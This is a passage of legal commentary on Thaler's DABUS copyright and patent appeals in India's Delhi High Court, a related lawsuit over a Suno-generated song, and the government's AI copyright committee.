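Thaler's earlier case was a writ petition about delay, and the Delhi High Court only asked the Registrar to hurry. In an appeal, a judge can examine the Registrar's reasoning and change the result.

Justice Jyoti Singh of the Delhi High Court decided *Dr. Ashok M Bhat versus Registrar of Copyrights & Anr* in May 2026. Bhat had objected to another person's application, but the Registrar rejected his objections and let the registration go ahead. Justice Singh set that decision aside and cancelled the registration herself, without sending the matter back.

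The judge did not have to weigh any legal arguments, because the person who had obtained the registration no longer opposed the appeal, and the Registrar's lawyer then agreed too. The case therefore does not show how she would have ruled if the appeal had been contested. But Thaler's appeal could end similarly if he named himself as author and the Registrar accepted a neutral note about DABUS.

The application in Bhat's case also dated from 2022, and the Registrar did not decide it until June 2025. Objections would have slowed it, but the Office's delay in Thaler's case may still have had less to do with AI than it seemed.

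Justice Kaurav's notice indicates only that the appeal deserves an answer. It does not suspend the August decision or suggest who will win. In March 2026, for example, Justice Gedela issued notice on a request for an injunction in another case but declined in the same order to grant one for the time being.

The hearing in March 2027 may not be the last. Justice Singh (2026), in *Fresenius Kabi Ipsum Srl vs The Asst Controller Of Patent*, decided a drug company's appeal 21 months after the Patent Office had refused its application. At that pace, Thaler would wait until the middle of 2028 for a decision, but one case is a weak basis for a forecast. The losing side can usually appeal again to a larger bench.

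### Four possible results

The court could uphold the rejection by agreeing only that DABUS cannot be entered as author and that Thaler refused to correct the entry. It would not need to decide who caused the picture to be created, so it could leave the most useful part of the August decision untested.

Justice Kaurav could instead send the matter back to the Registrar, but he would first have to find something the Registrar should have done differently. Thaler could point out that the Registrar never ruled on his argument about commissioned works, though a ruling on it would probably not help him.

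The note about DABUS is a more promising reason, because the Indian Copyright Office left open whether the rules allow a neutral note. A judge could let Thaler file corrected particulars with a draft note and tell the Registrar to decide whether the rules allow it. The Registrar's lawyers would presumably reply that Thaler already had this chance. The August decision describes his insistence on DABUS as his "deliberate and continuing case".

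A third possibility is an order to register the picture with Thaler as author and a note about DABUS. The court would have to agree with the Registrar that Thaler caused the picture to be created, and find that the register can contain such a note. Thaler would probably have to accept being the author even if the court refused the note.

The government could object that Thaler is asking on appeal for what he turned down in June. A similar objection succeeded in the United States, where he claimed too late to be the author himself. The objection is weaker in India because the Registrar recorded the proposal as Thaler's "alternative submission" and then decided who the author was, so the court would have a finding to review.

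The court is by far least likely to accept DABUS as the author. It would have to reverse the Registrar on both "person" and "causes", even though Thaler has conceded that DABUS is not a juristic person. It would then have to explain how the copyright passed to Thaler and how long it lasts. A judge has more freedom than a registrar to develop the law, but it would be strange to give Thaler more than he says the law allows.

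If Thaler keeps insisting that DABUS is the author, the court will probably uphold the rejection. If he now claims authorship himself, as Abbott said he would, he has a fair chance of getting a certificate in his own name, with or without the note.

### Could Thaler lose the finding of originality?

Thaler won on originality, so he has no reason to challenge that finding. The respondent is the Registrar, who made it.

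It could still be challenged, however. In ordinary Indian civil appeals, a respondent can defend the result by arguing that the lower court should also have ruled for them on a point they lost. The government's lawyers might likewise try to argue that the rejection was also right because a picture that nobody composed is not original. The Copyright Office suggested this in its objections of May 2026. But the lawyers would be contradicting the Registrar's conclusion, and they don't need this argument to defend the rejection.

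The judge could also raise the point himself. He does not have to address it if he upholds the rejection or sends back only the question of the note. It is harder to avoid if he orders registration, because the Registrar would then have to register a copyright that may not exist.

In that case both sides, and the amicus curiae from the Registrar's hearings, would have said on record that the picture is original. The judge might want another independent lawyer to argue that it is not.

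Thaler would have a stronger answer if he claimed to be the author, because he could then present his own choices, perhaps including the zone-plate "hot button", as skill and judgment.

### An AI-made song in the same court

*Tarun Chaudhary & Anr. versus Kuldeep Meena & Ors* (2026), a Delhi High Court suit over the Hindi song "Teri Yaadon Ki Chadar Odhe", is closer than Thaler's case to the disputes that businesses are likely to have, because nobody else is claiming Thaler's picture. The song's music came from the AI generator Suno. The plaintiffs asked for 25 million rupees in damages with 24% interest, records of what the song had earned, and its removal from every platform.

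The plaintiffs mentioned Suno to prove that they had bought the song from its rightful owner, not to establish anything about AI. The seller held a commercial licence for the program when he generated the music in November 2025. The defendants then used that disclosure against the plaintiffs. Google, for example, quoted the American judgment against Thaler, including its phrase about forcing "a square peg into a textual round hole".

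The quotation was not very apt, because nobody was proposing Suno as the author. The question under Section 2(d)(vi) was which person had caused the music to be created, and the seller was the obvious candidate because he wrote the words and ran the program.

Justice Gedela, who called the situation "piquant", did not say whether the seller met that test.

The plaintiffs had also made their case harder than necessary. Justice Gedela noted that they were suing over the whole song and not separately over the lyrics, where their claim was much stronger.

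Section 2(d)(vi) does not cover sound recordings, whose author is the producer. If Suno generated a finished recording, the seller could perhaps also claim the recording as its producer, without showing that he had caused the music to be created. Justice Gedela's order does not discuss this argument.

He made that order five months before the August decision. The plaintiffs can now cite the Registrar's view that the person behind a computer-generated work can be its author. The Registrar is a defendant in their suit and would find it awkward to dispute that view.

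An infringement court must still decide for itself whether a work has copyright, and a defendant facing a large claim has a strong incentive to dispute the copyright. For an AI-made song already earning money, the resulting delay in getting an injunction can matter as much as the final judgment.

### The patent appeal

Thaler's other appeal in the High Court concerns a food container with a fractal wall, whose shape repeats at different scales so that containers can fit together. He applied for an Indian patent on 5 May 2020 and named DABUS as the inventor. Neeraj Kumar Meena, an Assistant Controller at the Patent Office, refused application 202017019068 on 15 April 2026, six days after the order in the copyright case. On 30 July the High Court asked the Patent Office to respond to Thaler's appeal.

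Meena refused the application for two independent reasons, as Intepat's *AI Inventor in India* explains. Meena found that DABUS could not be an inventor and that the container lacked an inventive step because it would have been obvious to a packaging engineer. Earlier containers had surfaces that locked together, and Thaler had supplied no comparative data showing that a fractal surface worked better. The application would therefore have failed even with a human inventor. Thaler has to win on both points, so the court could dismiss his appeal without ruling on DABUS.

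Borthakur (2026), in *The Thaler Decision in India and the Crisis of Anthropocentric Patent Theory*, sets out the arguments about the inventor. Thaler submitted that:

- the Patents Act does not say that an inventor must be human
- it defines "person" as including the government, which is not human either
- he owned the DABUS source code and computer, and paid for their upkeep
- refusing to recognise AI inventors would leave genuine inventions without protection.

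Meena replied that the Act has to be read as a whole. Under Section 6, only an inventor, someone the inventor has assigned the right to apply, or a dead inventor's legal representative can apply for a patent. DABUS cannot assign anything or die and leave a representative, whereas the government can own property, assign rights and be sued.

Accounts differ on whether Meena required a human inventor. The European Commission's *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) says he required a "natural or legally recognized person", while Borthakur concludes that only human beings qualify. Meena's reasoning about death and succession suggests he meant a human being, but DABUS fails either test.

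This reasoning closely resembles the Registrar's on "person". The results differ because the Patents Act has no clause on computer-generated inventions. Once Meena had excluded DABUS, no inventor was left, since Thaler had said that no human qualified. The Registrar could exclude DABUS and still find an author, because Section 2(d)(vi) makes someone the author of a computer-generated work without requiring that person to have composed it.

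Thaler's argument about a gap in protection is therefore much stronger for patents. If DABUS devised the container but cannot be its inventor, nobody can patent it, whereas Thaler can claim copyright in the picture himself. Intepat also thinks a later amendment cannot fix the patent defect, because it existed when Thaler filed, while he could have amended the copyright application.

Thaler may find it hard to keep his two cases consistent, and government lawyers could quote what he says in one against him in the other. In the patent hearing on 12 March, his agent said that AI could sign a document proving Thaler's right to apply. By June his side had conceded in the copyright case that DABUS cannot assign rights. He also told the Patent Office about a 2021 parliamentary report that recommended a separate category of rights for AI-related inventions, a recommendation that suggests existing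 law is inadequate. In the copyright case he relied on the minister's 2024 statement that existing law is adequate.

Borthakur accepts that Meena applied the Patents Act faithfully, but argues that India is promoting AI-driven innovation while its patent law has no coherent rule for inventions made by AI. That is a reasonable complaint to make to Parliament, but it applies less to copyright, for which Parliament enacted a rule in 1994, though an incomplete one.

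Kalyan Kankanala, an intellectual-property lawyer, had formally opposed the patent. Meena dismissed his opposition because the provision he used concerns whether a claimed invention is patentable, not who invented it. According to IIPLA, an intellectual-property association, Meena's refusal still incorporated several of Kankanala's arguments. The overlap doesn't prove that he supplied them, since the Patent Office had objected to a non-human inventor in its first examination report, in October 2021, and foreign courts had used much the same reasoning.

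Kankanala is a senior lawyer at BananaIP, the firm that published an accessible transcription of the Registrar's August decision. BananaIP says it did not change the substantive wording and that the official order is authoritative.

### Will the government change the Act?

The government might change the law before the courts settle it, though it shows little sign of doing so. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, set up an eight-member committee on AI and copyright. DPIIT's *One nation one license one payment* (2025), the committee's first working paper, lists two subjects: the use of protected works to train AI, and whether AI output can have copyright and who its author is, including questions of moral rights and liability.

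The committee's first paper, published on 8 December 2025, dealt with AI training. The committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers use all lawfully accessed works and require them to pay the copyright holders. Three days later, the committee's head, Himani Pande, said a second paper, on AI output, would follow in about two months, PTI reported. According to *Centre plans second paper on AI-generated content* (Gupta, 2025), the second paper would also consider how far prompting counts as creative work, which the Registrar's decision leaves unclear.

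The second paper was still unwritten in October 2026, eight months late, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). It does not appear to have come out since. The committee's job includes advising whether the Act needs amendment, but the government has not proposed changing the rules on authorship.

In January 2026, two in-house lawyers at the film company Bhansali Productions criticised the first paper for not saying who the author of an AI-generated work is. Writing in Bar and Bench's *India's generative AI moment*, they argued that ownership can't be settled until the Act identifies the author. The Registrar has since shown that the existing clause can identify an author in at least one case. The lawyers still have a point about companies that develop and deploy AI systems for other people to use, because his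 decision gives them little guidance.

The Copyright Office and the committee both belong to DPIIT, so the department advises on what the law should be while one of its offices defends an interpretation of the current law in court. DPIIT could reasonably wait for the High Court's ruling before proposing an amendment. The court may prefer to leave the wider questions to Parliament, as the Registrar did.
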